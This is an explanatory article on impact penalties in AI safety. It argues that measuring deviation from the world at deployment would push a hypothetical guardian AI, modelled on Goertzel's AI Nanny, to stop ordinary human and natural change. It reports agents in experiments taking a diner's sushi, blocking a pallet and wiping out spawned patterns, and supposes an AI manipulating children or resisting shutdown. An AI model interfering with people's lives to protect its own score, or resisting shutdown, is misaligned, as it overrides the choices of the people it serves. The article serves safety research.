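# Starting-state baselines: why measuring impact against the world at deployment pushes a guardian AI to stop ordinary change

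## Impact penalties and the idea of a guardian AI

An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI's reward in proportion to how far the world departs from a reference state, called the baseline. AI safety researchers devised such penalties for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. They wanted to keep an AI from doing damage that nobody had thought to forbid. If designers fix the baseline as the world on the day of deployment, the AI loses reward for later changes even when people or natural processes cause them, so it has a reason to prevent those changes.

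A small household robot acting on that reason would do little harm. The reason would matter far more in a guardian AI, a hypothetical and very capable system whose task is to prevent catastrophes and otherwise leave people to run their own affairs. No such system exists, so everything known about how one would behave under an impact penalty comes from formal argument, experiments in tiny simulated worlds and thought experiments.

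### Side effects and the trouble with lists

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the usual example of a negative side effect, meaning damage incidental to a task. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The robot assigns zero value to anything its objective leaves out, so even a tiny gain in speed outweighs keeping the vase intact.

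A designer who foresees that the robot might break a vase can subtract reward for it. But the robot might also short out electrical sockets or dent walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could identify and penalise every possible disruption. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of simple simulated test environments, likewise criticises explicit lists of constraints as very laborious to write, brittle, and unlikely to carry over to new settings. In practice, designers patch the reward several times as they discover faults. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans pointed out that even after this patching, nobody can guarantee that the AI will behave well in a situation it has not met before.

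They also explained why the omissions tend to concern the environment rather than the task. One can think of the reward a designer wants as having one part about the task and another about everything else in the environment. The task part is comparatively easy to write down because the designer built the AI for the task and has thought about it. The other part is harder because it has to cover whatever might go wrong anywhere. A general penalty on change is a coarse substitute for the second part, and the same penalty might serve many different AIs, since knocking over furniture is as bad when a painting robot does it as when a cleaning robot does.

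Amodei and colleagues justified penalizing change on the grounds that the environment is already fairly good by human standards, so a random change is more likely to harm than to help. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) attributes this to people having spent a long time arranging the world to suit themselves, and adds that their continued activity may keep moving it towards states they want. That second point is hard to reconcile with a penalty on all change, because people's past work is a reason to protect the world from a careless AI but hardly a reason to protect it from people.

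Researchers now also worry about unrequested changes made by agents built on language models, which act by calling software tools. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly addressed this problem when evaluating such agents, for instance by giving an agent simulated tools and watching for risky actions. Penalties inside the reward are still studied mainly in reinforcement learning.

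### The penalty formula

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the penalty in a form that, with small changes of notation, covers most proposals in the field. Time runs in steps. At each step *t* the AI receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here sₜ is the state of the environment at step *t*, aₜ is the action the AI takes in that state, and r is the task reward, such as points for delivering the box. The action leads to the next state, sₜ₊₁, which the designer compares with a baseline state, s′ₜ₊₁. The deviation measure d turns the difference between these two states into a number, and the penalty weight β sets how much that number counts against the task reward.

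Some invented figures show what β does. Suppose the robot earns 50 points for delivering the box, loses 2 points in time if it walks round the vase, and causes a deviation of 1 if it breaks the vase, which for simplicity counts only once. If β is 1, breaking the vase loses fewer points than the detour, so the robot breaks it. If β is 10, the robot takes the detour. Krakovna and colleagues also consider an AI whose task is to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Suppose the omelette earns 50 points and the broken eggs are also a deviation of 1. If β is 10, the AI still cooks and comes out 40 points ahead. If β is 100, it leaves the eggs alone. A penalty is preferable to a flat prohibition because a large enough reward can outweigh it, whereas a rule against ever making the starting state unrecoverable would forbid the omelette however much anyone wanted it.

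The right β therefore lies in a range that depends on the task, and designers have to search for it. For each penalty in each simulated environment, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best results. They judged the results by a score that measured what the designers actually wanted, which the AI could not observe. This is sensible when the environment is a small grid and a training run consists of 10,000 short episodes, but the designers of a guardian AI would have only one world to work with and no such score.

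The formula contains two further choices. The baseline is what the designer compares the world with, and the deviation measure determines how large a given difference is. Two designers might both compare a room with its condition this morning, while one counts the objects out of place and the other estimates how hard it would be to put them back. The result can also depend on how the designer describes the room. Amodei and colleagues noted that a spinning fan may register as a constant environment or a constantly changing one, depending on how the designer represents the state and measures distance. Krakovna and colleagues separated the two choices because they cause different kinds of bad behaviour, and a better deviation measure does not necessarily fix a problem caused by the baseline.

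### Three baselines in one kitchen

Suppose a family switches on a household robot at eight in the morning. A whole loaf lies on the table, the dishes are dirty and the window is open. By nine the children have eaten half the loaf. The robot has washed the dishes and then, as its latest action, shut the window. Researchers have proposed three states with which to compare the kitchen at nine:

- The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the AI began work, held fixed from then on: the kitchen at eight.
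- The inaction baseline is the world as it would now be if the AI had done nothing since deployment: the kitchen at nine, with a robot that never moved.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would now be if the AI had done nothing instead of its latest action: the kitchen at nine, with the dishes washed and the window still open.

| | Loaf | Dishes | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual kitchen at nine | half eaten | clean | shut |
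| Starting-state baseline | whole | dirty | open |
| Inaction baseline | half eaten | dirty | open |
| Stepwise inaction baseline | half eaten | clean | open |

The robot never touched the bread, and in the loaf column both inaction baselines match the actual kitchen. Only the starting-state baseline differs. If the deviation measure counts bread, the robot loses reward when the children eat it for breakfast, and it could avoid the loss by keeping the bread from them. A reason to interfere that comes from the penalty rather than the task is called an interference incentive.

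Amodei and colleagues recognized early on that an AI penalized for distance from an initial state would resist the natural evolution of its environment and the actions of other agents, and they called such a penalty very naive. They suggested comparing against what would happen under a passive policy instead. Later work developed this idea into the two inaction baselines, which have faults of their own. Krakovna and colleagues nevertheless called the starting-state baseline a natural choice and observed that existing methods for safe learning rely on it, including methods in which a robot learns to return its surroundings to their initial condition. The starting-state baseline works well when the AI is the only source of change.

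### Goertzel's AI Nanny

A robot that breaks a vase leaves its owner worse off than having no robot at all, though, as Marklund and colleagues remarked, this is hardly a catastrophe. A more capable AI could do more harm, and the best-known sketch of an AI with both the power and the mandate to watch over humanity comes from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) argued that technologies such as synthetic biology, nanotechnology and AI were giving ever smaller groups ever greater destructive power, and that governments were too slow to keep up. He also thought that nobody knew how to build a vastly superhuman AI that would reliably respect human values, so he proposed first building a more modest AI to keep the planet safe while people worked on that problem.

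The "AI Nanny" would be somewhat more intelligent than humans, perhaps as far above them as they are above apes. It would have access to powerful surveillance systems worldwide, both online and physical. It would also control a huge number of robots and be connected to automated buildings, robot factories and self-driving cars. Goertzel gave it several built-in goals. It would have to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It would help to abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of basic goods, and it would prevent the development of any technology that threatened its ability to pursue its other goals. It would be strongly inhibited from taking actions whose results a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance. It would also be inhibited from altering its own goals or rapidly changing its own intelligence, and it would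 listen to thoughtful people who suggested that it had misread its instructions.

Goertzel meant the arrangement to be temporary. One of his premises was that a permanent or very long constraint on new technology is undesirable, and he chose the word "nanny" because a nanny leaves once the children have grown up. But he admitted that 200 years was an arbitrary figure, and that people might launch the Nanny again for another couple of centuries if the hard problems remained unsolved. His 2012 article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a version designed to permanently prevent the Singularity, the arrival of dramatically superhuman AI.

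A guardian AI, as the term is used here, has a narrower job than Goertzel's Nanny. It prevents catastrophes but has no instructions to abolish poverty or death. Like the Nanny, it has wide surveillance, can act anywhere and operates for a long time.

Goertzel did not propose an impact penalty. The nearest thing on his list is the inhibition against results that a strong majority would oppose, which depends on what people would think of an outcome rather than on how far the outcome lies from a baseline. The following discussion of starting-state baselines therefore concerns what would happen if somebody built a system like the Nanny and added an impact penalty. It is not a criticism of the Nanny as he described it.

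### Why a guardian might have a penalty

There are fairly good reasons to give a guardian AI an impact penalty. Preventing a catastrophe may require large actions, such as closing a laboratory, seizing a shipment or halting a line of research. An AI rewarded only for the absence of catastrophes has no incentive to protect anything else, just as the box-moving robot has no incentive to protect the vase. It would shut a thousand harmless laboratories to remove a slight risk from one. An impact penalty gives it a reason to find the smallest intervention that prevents the catastrophe.

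The guardian's goals may also be wrong. Goertzel called specifying the Nanny's goals precisely a tough problem without a perfect solution, and granted that the AI might misinterpret even the instruction to be open-minded about misinterpretation. He imagined someone discovering a fatal flaw shortly after launch, too late to undo it, and offered no answer beyond "Oops." In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) thought the idea had promise, but said the Nanny would need precisely specified goals to stop rival AIs without harming human interests. They thought it unclear whether these would be easier to define than a less restricted AI's goals. *Nanny AI*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, reports a stronger objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, that making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a fully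 friendly AI. An impact penalty is an attractive hedge for anyone who accepts some version of this worry. It doesn't require a complete account of human interests, and it might limit the damage if the account in the task reward is mistaken.

However, how well this hedge works depends on its baseline, and the robot example makes the choice of baseline look less important than it is. The robot finishes in seconds, and nothing else in the room moves in that time, so the starting state is the same as the state that would result if the robot did nothing. For a guardian AI, the two are the same only at the moment it starts work.

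Suppose operators switch on a guardian AI on 1 January 2040 to prevent engineered pandemics, meaning outbreaks of a disease that someone designed or modified in a laboratory. The guardian monitors laboratories and orders for synthetic DNA, and it can block a delivery or close a building. It earns task reward for every day without an engineered pandemic and loses β times the world's deviation from a baseline. On 1 January 2050, the inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the guardian had done nothing for ten years, which might include a pandemic. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be that day without the guardian's latest action, such as blocking one order for DNA. The starting-state baseline is still the world of 1 January 2040, and it will be the same in 2240 if the guardian runs for 200 years.

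By 2050, children have been born, old people have died, voters have replaced their governments, chemists have invented drugs, and a river has changed course. This is ordinary change, which people and nature bring about without the AI, and none of it is a catastrophe. But each change is a difference between 2050 and 2040, so it reduces the guardian's reward unless the deviation measure overlooks it.

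## Why a starting-state baseline charges an AI for changes it did not cause

Amodei and colleagues wrote the starting-state penalty as d(sᵢ, s₀), where sᵢ is the present state and s₀ is the initial state. The penalty depends only on these two states, not on what caused the difference between them. Suppose a storm, a neighbour and the AI each break a vase. If d counts vases, the AI loses reward for all three, including the two it did not break.

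### From a warning to a definition

Amodei and colleagues preferred to compare an AI's impact with that of a passive policy, where a policy is the rule by which an AI picks an action in each state. A robot following their "null" policy might just stand in place. But they saw that passivity is hard to define, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may do more damage than one that keeps walking.

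In *Low impact artificial intelligences* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein took doing nothing to mean that nobody ever switches the AI on. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that she thought the comparison with an inaction counterfactual first appeared there, though the null policy of 2016 comes close.

In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues named the unwanted behaviour interference. They illustrated it with a simulated restaurant in which an AI under a starting-state penalty takes a diner's sushi off the conveyor belt, but they did not yet have a definition. Krakovna recalled on AXRP that she had found it difficult to describe exactly what interference was. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gave a formal definition.

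Later reviewers have treated the objection as more or less decisive. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, gave the starting-state baseline two short paragraphs. They noted that it gives an AI an incentive to force the environment back to its initial state, and dropped it because "this level of stagnation does not seem desirable in the real world". They ran no experiment, and didn't need one to show that the incentive exists, because it follows from a short calculation. The incentive's strength and the range of changes it covers depend on more than the baseline.

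### Total change and the AI's share of it

Researchers have illustrated the choice of baseline with a bus ride during which one person clumsily steps on a passenger's foot and another steals her wallet. To find out how much worse off the ride left her, the passenger should compare her situation now with her situation before she boarded, which counts both the foot and the wallet. But if she wants to know how much harm the clumsy person did, she should compare her situation now with what it would be if that person had done nothing. The thief would still have her wallet, so the clumsy person is responsible only for the foot.

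Both comparisons are correct, but they measure different things. A penalty is meant to influence what one person does, so it should use the comparison that isolates that person's contribution. A starting-state baseline uses the other comparison, which, like fining the clumsy passenger for the stolen wallet, penalizes someone for changes they did not cause.

For a guardian AI, the total change since deployment can be far larger than the change it caused. After ten years, it might have blocked some orders for DNA and closed a few laboratories. Those actions and their effects would be a tiny part of everything that had changed on Earth.

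A starting-state baseline distorts an AI's behaviour when it penalises changes that other people or nature would bring about and that the AI could stop. A penalty for a change the AI cannot stop is unfair, but it does not affect the AI's choices. Suppose the household robot starts work in daylight and loses 5 points at sunset because the sky has changed. It loses those points whether it washes the dishes, smashes them or stands still, so the ranking of its options stays the same. But if it would also lose points when someone eats the bread, it can avoid that loss by putting the bread out of reach.

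Designers cannot remove the distortion by adjusting the penalty weight β either, because β multiplies the AI's own changes and everyone else's equally. In the earlier vase example, the robot takes the 2-point detour only if β is above 2. But if an eaten loaf counts as much as a broken vase, then at any β above 2 the robot will also give up 2 points to keep the loaf from the children. If a designer lowers β enough that the robot lets the children eat, the robot will no longer take the detour and will break the vase.

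### The formal definition

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues defined interference relative to a default course of action, such as doing nothing, which they called the baseline policy, π′. They held that an AI should depart from π′ only to complete its task, and they counted any other departure as interference. To test whether a penalty encourages interference, one removes the task and looks at what the AI would do under the penalty alone.

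In symbols, set the task reward to zero everywhere, so that at step *t* the AI receives only an auxiliary reward uₜ. This is the general name for anything that designers add to the task reward to discourage side effects. For an impact penalty, uₜ = −β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁). The value of a policy π in this world without a task is

W(π) = E[u₀ + γu₁ + γ²u₂ + …]

E stands for the expected value, an average over chance events. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a point that arrives one step from now is worth 0.9 of a point today, and a point two steps away is worth 0.81. The auxiliary reward creates an interference incentive if there is any policy π for which

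W(π) > W(π′)

Krakovna said on AXRP that an AI should do nothing if nobody rewards it for a task, rather than confiscate people's sushi.

We can apply this test to a guardian AI by removing its reward for days without an engineered pandemic and checking whether any policy then scores better than leaving the world alone. The guardian is interfering in this sense if it blocks a harmless new drug because the drug did not exist in 2040, but not if it blocks a DNA order to earn the pandemic reward, since it is then acting for the sake of its task.

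The default course of action, π′, does not have to be safe or effective. Krakovna and colleagues intended it to represent what happens anyway, and they accepted that it can have bad outcomes. The AI does not cause those outcomes, so they do not count as its side effects. "Interference" is therefore a more neutral word than it sounds. If a penalty gave a robot its only reason to catch a falling child, that would also count as an interference incentive under the definition.

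Having an incentive to do something also doesn't mean the AI will do it. An AI with an incentive to guard the bread may still spend its time on the dishes if the task reward for the dishes is larger. The definition covers only the incentive that comes from the penalty, and the AI's behaviour depends on how that incentive compares with the rest of its reward.

### A world with two states

Krakovna and colleagues illustrated the definition with an environment that has two states, x₀ and x₁, and starts in x₀. One action moves the world to x₁, and another keeps it in x₀. Once the world is in x₁, no action leads back to x₀. The baseline policy always takes the action that leads to x₁.

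In the household kitchen, x₀ could be a whole loaf on the table and x₁ an empty table. If the robot does nothing, the children eat the loaf at the first step, and it cannot be restored. The loaf stays whole if the robot guards it at every step.

With a starting-state baseline, the actual state is always compared with x₀. This example measures deviation by unreachability, which Krakovna and colleagues defined in their 2018 paper as 1 − R, where R is how easily the robot could get from the actual state to the baseline state. R is 1 if the world is already in the baseline state and 0 if the robot cannot get there. Between these extremes, designers can make R smaller for each extra step the robot would need. While the loaf is whole, the deviation is 1 − 1 = 0. Once the loaf is gone, the deviation is permanently 1 − 0 = 1.

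Let γ be 0.9 and let there be no task reward. If the robot does nothing, it loses β at the first step, 0.9β at the second, 0.81β at the third and so on. The total loss is

β(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = β / (1 − 0.9) = 10β

Guarding the loaf forever has a value of 0 and doing nothing has a value of −10β, so the penalty creates an interference incentive for any β above zero.

The robot has a reason to guard the loaf even if it can only delay the children. If it holds them off for ten steps and then gives up, its loss shrinks to about 3.5β, because the penalty starts later and is discounted more. Raising the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the loss from doing nothing to 100β, because later penalties for the missing loaf are discounted less.

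Suppose the designers now change only the baseline. With the inaction baseline, the state at each step is compared with x₁. Letting the children eat produces x₁, so the deviation is zero and the robot loses nothing. Guarding keeps the world in x₀, from which the robot could reach x₁ in one step by standing aside. If R shrinks by a tenth for each step, R is 0.9 and the deviation is 0.1. The robot then loses 0.1β at the first step and β in total after discounting.

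| Total loss with γ = 0.9 | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Let the children eat the loaf | 10β | 0 |
| Guard the loaf for ever | 0 | β |

The change of baseline reverses the robot's preference. The inaction baseline is a little less reassuring if R is 1 whenever the AI could reach the baseline state at all, regardless of distance. Guarding then incurs no penalty either, so the two policies tie. A tie is not an interference incentive, because the definition requires a strictly higher value, but the penalty also gives the robot no reason to leave the loaf alone.

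### Paying an AI to keep options open

Krakovna and colleagues used the two-state world to analyse an auxiliary reward of their own, not a starting-state penalty, and they derived their condition for that reward.

They argued that side effects matter because people may later want other things done in the same environment. If a robot breaks a vase while crossing the room, nobody can later put flowers in it. So they proposed rewarding the AI for remaining able to complete possible future tasks. Each task is to reach some goal state, and completing it is worth less the longer it takes. A distribution F gives the probability of each task.

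In the kitchen, F(0) is the probability that the next task will call for a whole loaf, and F(1) is the probability that it will call for an empty table. While the loaf is whole, the robot could complete the loaf task at once, for a value of 1, and the table task one step later, for a value of γ. After the children have eaten, it could complete the table task at once, for a value of 1, and the loaf task never. Apart from terms that both policies share, guarding is worth F(0) + γF(1) and doing nothing is worth F(1). Guarding is better when

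F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1)

With γ at 0.9, the loaf task only has to be more than a tenth as likely as the table task. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the loaf task's probability has to be above one in eleven. Krakovna and colleagues concluded that the future-task reward creates an interference incentive for most distributions of future tasks.

The future-task reward creates this incentive for a different reason than a starting-state penalty does. In its basic form, it has no baseline. The robot guards the loaf because a whole loaf leaves more options open, not because the loaf was whole at eight o'clock. If nearly all future tasks called for an empty table, the robot would let the children eat. A starting-state penalty would still push the robot to preserve the initial state, however little anyone would want it later.

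Krakovna and colleagues showed that the usual reversibility reward, which gives an AI credit for being able to return to the starting state, is the special case of their reward in which the only possible future task is to restore that state. In the kitchen example, this means F(0) = 1 and F(1) = 0, so the condition becomes 1 > 0, which always holds. Rewarding an AI when the starting state is reachable differs from penalizing it when that state is unreachable only by a constant and a choice of scale, so in this example the same policy scores best under both.

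Other rewards for keeping options open have a similar fault. Krakovna and colleagues mentioned empowerment, a measure of how much control an AI's actions give it over the future. An AI that maximizes empowerment would tend to avoid irreversible damage, but it would also have a reason to interfere. Removing the starting state from the formula therefore may not solve the problem, because the formula also needs to represent what would have happened without the AI.

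Krakovna and colleagues compared the AI with an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy all along. The AI gets credit for a future task only once both it and the reference agent have completed the task. In the kitchen, the reference agent stood by while the children ate, so it can never complete the task that needs a whole loaf. The AI therefore gains nothing by saving the loaf. Krakovna and colleagues proved that, with this comparison, no policy scores better than the baseline policy when there is no task reward.

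The proof assumes a deterministic environment, where nothing happens by chance. Krakovna explained the difficulty with chance on AXRP by imagining a person who has a 10 per cent probability of walking in and eating the food. If the person was going to come, the AI should not take the food away. If the person was not going to come, the AI should not destroy the food, because it would then have caused the loss. The outcome should therefore be compared with what would have happened on that particular occasion, rather than with an average over the two possibilities. In a simulation, a designer can fix the random numbers and run the same occasion again without the AI. Krakovna described how to do something similar in the real world as an open question.

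### When the incentive appears

The two-state kitchen contains everything that interference requires. In a larger world, a starting-state penalty gives an AI a reason to stop a particular change if these conditions hold:

- The change would happen by default, without any action by the AI.
- The deviation measure registers the change.
- The AI can prevent or undo the change for less than the change would cost it.

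If a change would not happen without the AI, the AI is responsible for it, and the designers wanted to penalize it. But a starting-state baseline also penalizes changes that would happen anyway, so the more the world changes on its own, the more the AI is penalized for changes it did not cause.

The deviation measure limits the damage because the AI is penalized only for differences the measure detects. If it tracks only the position of the furniture, the robot has no reason to stop the family from eating, but it also has no reason to be careful with the bread or anything else that isn't furniture. Designers who want to protect things they forgot to list therefore have a reason to choose a measure that detects many kinds of change. Under a starting-state baseline, this also gives the AI a reason to stop other people from making those changes.

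The cost comparison can be made exact in a simple case. Suppose a change would add an amount Δ to the deviation at every step from now on, and the AI can prevent it by giving up C points of task reward once, straight away. Prevention pays if

C < βΔ / (1 − γ)

With β and Δ both at 1 and γ at 0.9, the robot would sacrifice up to 10 points of task reward to save the loaf. When saving it means standing guard all day, the robot would do so only if it lost less than 1 point per step.

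The AI also loses reward for changes it makes while preventing others. A barricade across the kitchen door was not there at eight o'clock, so it counts as a deviation. If it counts as a larger one than the missing loaf, the robot does better to let the children in. A starting-state penalty therefore favours methods of prevention that leave few traces. Putting the bread on a high shelf would incur a smaller penalty than barricading the door, and persuading the children that they aren't hungry might incur a smaller one still.

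Sometimes the AI cannot reduce the penalty. When Krakovna and colleagues tested the reversibility reward in their simulated sushi restaurant in 2020, the AI left the diner's food alone, although the reward depends on the starting state. In that small world the AI could not restore the original arrangement whatever it did, so the reward was zero with or without the sushi. Krakovna called this an artefact of the environment. As in the sunset case, the AI could not improve its score by interfering. A household robot likewise cannot prevent most changes outside the kitchen, but a guardian AI with worldwide surveillance and the means to act anywhere could prevent many of them.

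## Which changes the penalty would stop, depending on how change is measured

Even when a guardian AI can prevent a change, its reason to do so depends on the deviation measure. With the same starting-state baseline, one measure would penalize the guardian for an election and another would not. Researchers have tried four measures in small simulated worlds.

### Four measures of deviation

The simplest measure is plain distance, which adds up the differences between two states. If fᵢ(s) is the value of the i-th feature of state s, such as the number of loaves on the table, the distance from the starting state s₀ is

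d(s; s₀) = Σᵢ |fᵢ(s) − fᵢ(s₀)|

Plain distance doesn't depend on whether anyone could reverse a difference. Opening a window and smashing it count the same if each changes the value of one feature.

Unreachability, the measure in the two-state kitchen, is 1 − R. Krakovna and colleagues defined R, the reachability of state y from state x, as

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γᵣᴺ]

Here N is the number of steps the AI needs to get from x to y under policy π, and γᵣ is a discount factor for distance. If γᵣ is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.9. If γᵣ is 1, distance does not matter, and R is the highest probability with which the AI could ever reach y. Because R is a maximum over π, it depends on the AI's own best policy for reaching y, which the AI must be able to follow but doesn't have to.

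Unreachability rises to its maximum of 1 at the first irreversible change, so breaking a hundred vases carries the same penalty as breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in an environment where an AI has to push a box out of its way. The shorter route leaves the box permanently stuck in a corner, while a slightly longer one leaves it where the AI can still move it. Neither route lets the AI restore the starting state exactly, so both receive the full penalty. The AI took the shorter route under all three baselines.

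They proposed relative reachability to fix this. It averages the loss of reachability over every possible state, not just the baseline state:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

S is the set of all possible states x, |S| is their number, and s′ is the baseline state. Suppose a room contains three vases that the robot can break but not mend. At the start, the robot can reach all eight combinations of whole and broken vases. After one vase breaks, it can reach only four, so the average loss is 0.5. The loss rises to 0.75 after the second vase breaks and 0.875 after the third. More damage means a larger penalty, but each broken vase adds half as much as the one before. In a room with twenty vases, the first would still add 0.5 and the last less than a millionth. The additions shrink this way because every state has equal weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggested weighting states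 differently, since people care much more about reaching some than others.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, considered goals instead of states. They reasoned that designers may give an AI the wrong reward and correct it later, so the AI should remain able to pursue the right one. Nobody knows in advance what the right one is, but an AI that stays able to pursue many other goals will probably stay able to pursue that one too. Their measure is called attainable utility. They defined it by comparison with doing nothing, and Krakovna and colleagues rewrote it so that it can take any baseline:

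d(s; s′) = (1/|G|) Σ_g |V_g(s′) − V_g(s)|

G is a set of goals, each with its own reward, and V_g(s) is the most reward the AI could get from state s if it pursued goal g. Turner and colleagues generated the goals at random and found that as few as five were enough to discourage side effects in their small environments.

The two formulas also treat gains differently. Relative reachability uses a truncated difference, max(…, 0), which counts only losses, while attainable utility uses an absolute difference, which also counts gains. Designers can combine either kind of difference with either measure. Turner and colleagues penalized gains to keep an AI from preserving its own abilities by resisting shutdown.

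The household kitchen shows how far these choices can diverge. Suppose the robot can throw food away but cannot bake bread or make jam. One morning the children eat the loaf. On another morning, a neighbour who has never called before brings a jar of jam. The kitchen has four possible states, with or without a loaf and with or without jam. For attainable utility, let there be two goals, serving toast and serving bread with jam, each worth 1 if the robot can achieve it and 0 otherwise. With γᵣ at 1 and the kitchen at eight o'clock as the baseline, the deviations are:

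| Measure | Children eat the loaf | Neighbour brings jam |
|---|---|---|
| Plain distance | 1 | 1 |
| Unreachability | 1 | 0 |
| Relative reachability, truncated | 0.25 | 0 |
| Relative reachability, absolute | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Attainable utility, truncated | 0.5 | 0 |
| Attainable utility, absolute | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Every measure gives the robot a reason to guard the bread. The jam incurs no penalty under unreachability, because the robot could restore the kitchen by throwing the jar away. It also incurs none under the truncated measures, because nothing has become harder to reach. Under absolute relative reachability, the jam counts twice as much as the missing loaf, because it makes two new states reachable, while the children's breakfast makes only one unreachable. That would give the robot a reason to throw the jam away or keep the neighbour out.

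### The sushi restaurant

In a 2019 revision of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues compared unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility in the simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish one square to the right after each of the AI's actions, and a hungry person eats the dish if it reaches the end of the belt. The AI earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt on the way.

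They trained the AI by tabular Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each state and corrects it from experience. They ran each combination 20 times with different random numbers and scaled the results so that 1 meant the best possible behaviour and 0 meant taking the dish. An AI with no penalty scored 0.8 because it had no reason to prefer either route and usually left the dish alone. With a starting-state baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility scored 0. With either of the inaction baselines, all three measures scored close to 1. Truncated and absolute differences gave similar results, which makes sense because both count losses and an eaten dish is a loss.

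Krakovna and colleagues tuned β for each measure, so a score of 0 means that even the best value they tried failed to protect the diner's meal. But both routes took equally long, so the AI gave up nothing by taking the dish, and even a very small penalty could have determined its choice. The experiment therefore shows the direction of the incentive but little about how much task reward an AI would give up to follow it.

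With unreachability and a starting-state baseline, the AI left the dish alone only because it could not get back to the starting state by either route. With the later reversibility reward, it left the dish alone for the same reason.

Turner and colleagues found interference in another environment, where a pallet moves towards a person and an AI on its way to a goal can block it. The AI planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the environment, and its penalty measured changes in attainable utility across 30 randomly generated goals. When the penalty measured these changes from the starting state, the AI stopped the pallet from reaching the person. Turner and colleagues also noted that a starting-state baseline can penalize something as harmless as the moving hands of a clock.

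Krakovna and colleagues reused the restaurant scenario in 2020 to test their reward for keeping future tasks possible. This time, the AI had to take a longer route to remove the dish. One version calculated the reward exactly, and another estimated it with a neural network. The table gives the average number of times per episode that the AI interfered with the dish.

| Version of the AI | Without a baseline policy | With a baseline policy |
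|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 1 | 0 |
| Neural network | 0.64 | 0.05 |

Here the AI did sacrifice something, because it delayed its own reward to take the dish. Krakovna and colleagues had chosen the largest β that still let the AI complete its task, which made interference more likely. The baseline policy removed most of the interference without making the AI more careless. In a separate environment, the neural-network version broke a vase in about 12 per cent of episodes with or without the baseline policy. These results are only indirect evidence about starting-state baselines, since the basic future-task reward doesn't use one.

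### A larger world that keeps changing

The restaurant has only one moving dish, but *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) tested a starting-state penalty in a much busier environment, based on John Conway's Game of Life. In that game, each cell of a grid is alive or dead, and at every step it survives, dies or comes to life depending on how many of its eight neighbours are alive. Simple starting patterns can grow, oscillate or collapse in ways that are hard to predict.

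SafeLife puts an AI into such a grid, 26 cells by 26 in the test levels, and rewards it for building certain patterns or removing red ones. Fragile green patterns lie in the way, and the reward does not depend on them. Some levels also contain spawners, which create new yellow cells at random. Wainwright and Eckersley penalized plain distance from the starting state. They subtracted a fixed amount from the reward for each cell that departed from its starting value and gave the same amount back if the AI restored it. Cells that held the AI or its goals did not count. They chose this penalty partly because it did not require simulating what would have happened without the AI, but they did not expect it to work well in a changing world. They wrote that a starting-state baseline "counts all natural dynamics as side effects".

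The clearest results come from levels in which the AI had to remove red cells while spawners produced yellow ones. Wainwright and Eckersley scored disturbance by comparing the final patterns with those that would have formed if the AI had done nothing, so the yellow column below measures the AI's interference. A score of about 0.1 for yellow cells is random noise.

| Penalty per changed cell | Share of task completed | Steps taken | Green disturbance | Yellow disturbance |
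|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 131 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 988 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 998 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 1,001 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

With a penalty of 0.5, the AI completed nearly as much of its task as before, but it almost wiped out the yellow patterns. Wainwright and Eckersley observed that such an AI would rather destroy the spawners than let them create anything. It also stayed in each level almost until the 1,000-step limit. They explained that leaving would have started a new level with new spawners, and therefore large new penalties. A penalty of 1.0 protected the green patterns much better, but the AI was still destroying the yellow ones and completed less than a third of its task.

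At a penalty of 1.5, the AI did almost nothing, and the yellow patterns survived. It had more incentive to suppress them than at lower penalties, but the random penalties kept it from learning from its successes. In levels where the AI had to build patterns instead of removing them, yellow disturbance stayed at about 0.1 for penalties of 0.5 and 1.0. An AI that had practised building may not have learned how to clear cells away. If so, the low disturbance reflects a lack of skill, which we could not count on in a guardian AI.

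The same penalty worked fairly well in the static version of the removal task, which has no spawners. A penalty of 1.0 cut green disturbance from 0.27 to 0.19, and the share of the task completed fell only from 0.76 to 0.70.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) repeated the comparison with a similar penalty. In static levels, this penalty limited side effects, often better than the attainable-utility penalty did, although the AI earned less reward. In levels with spawners, the AI wandered erratically and usually earned no reward. The difficulty of those levels does not explain this failure, because an AI with an attainable-utility penalty measured against doing nothing earned 11 per cent more reward there than an AI with no penalty.

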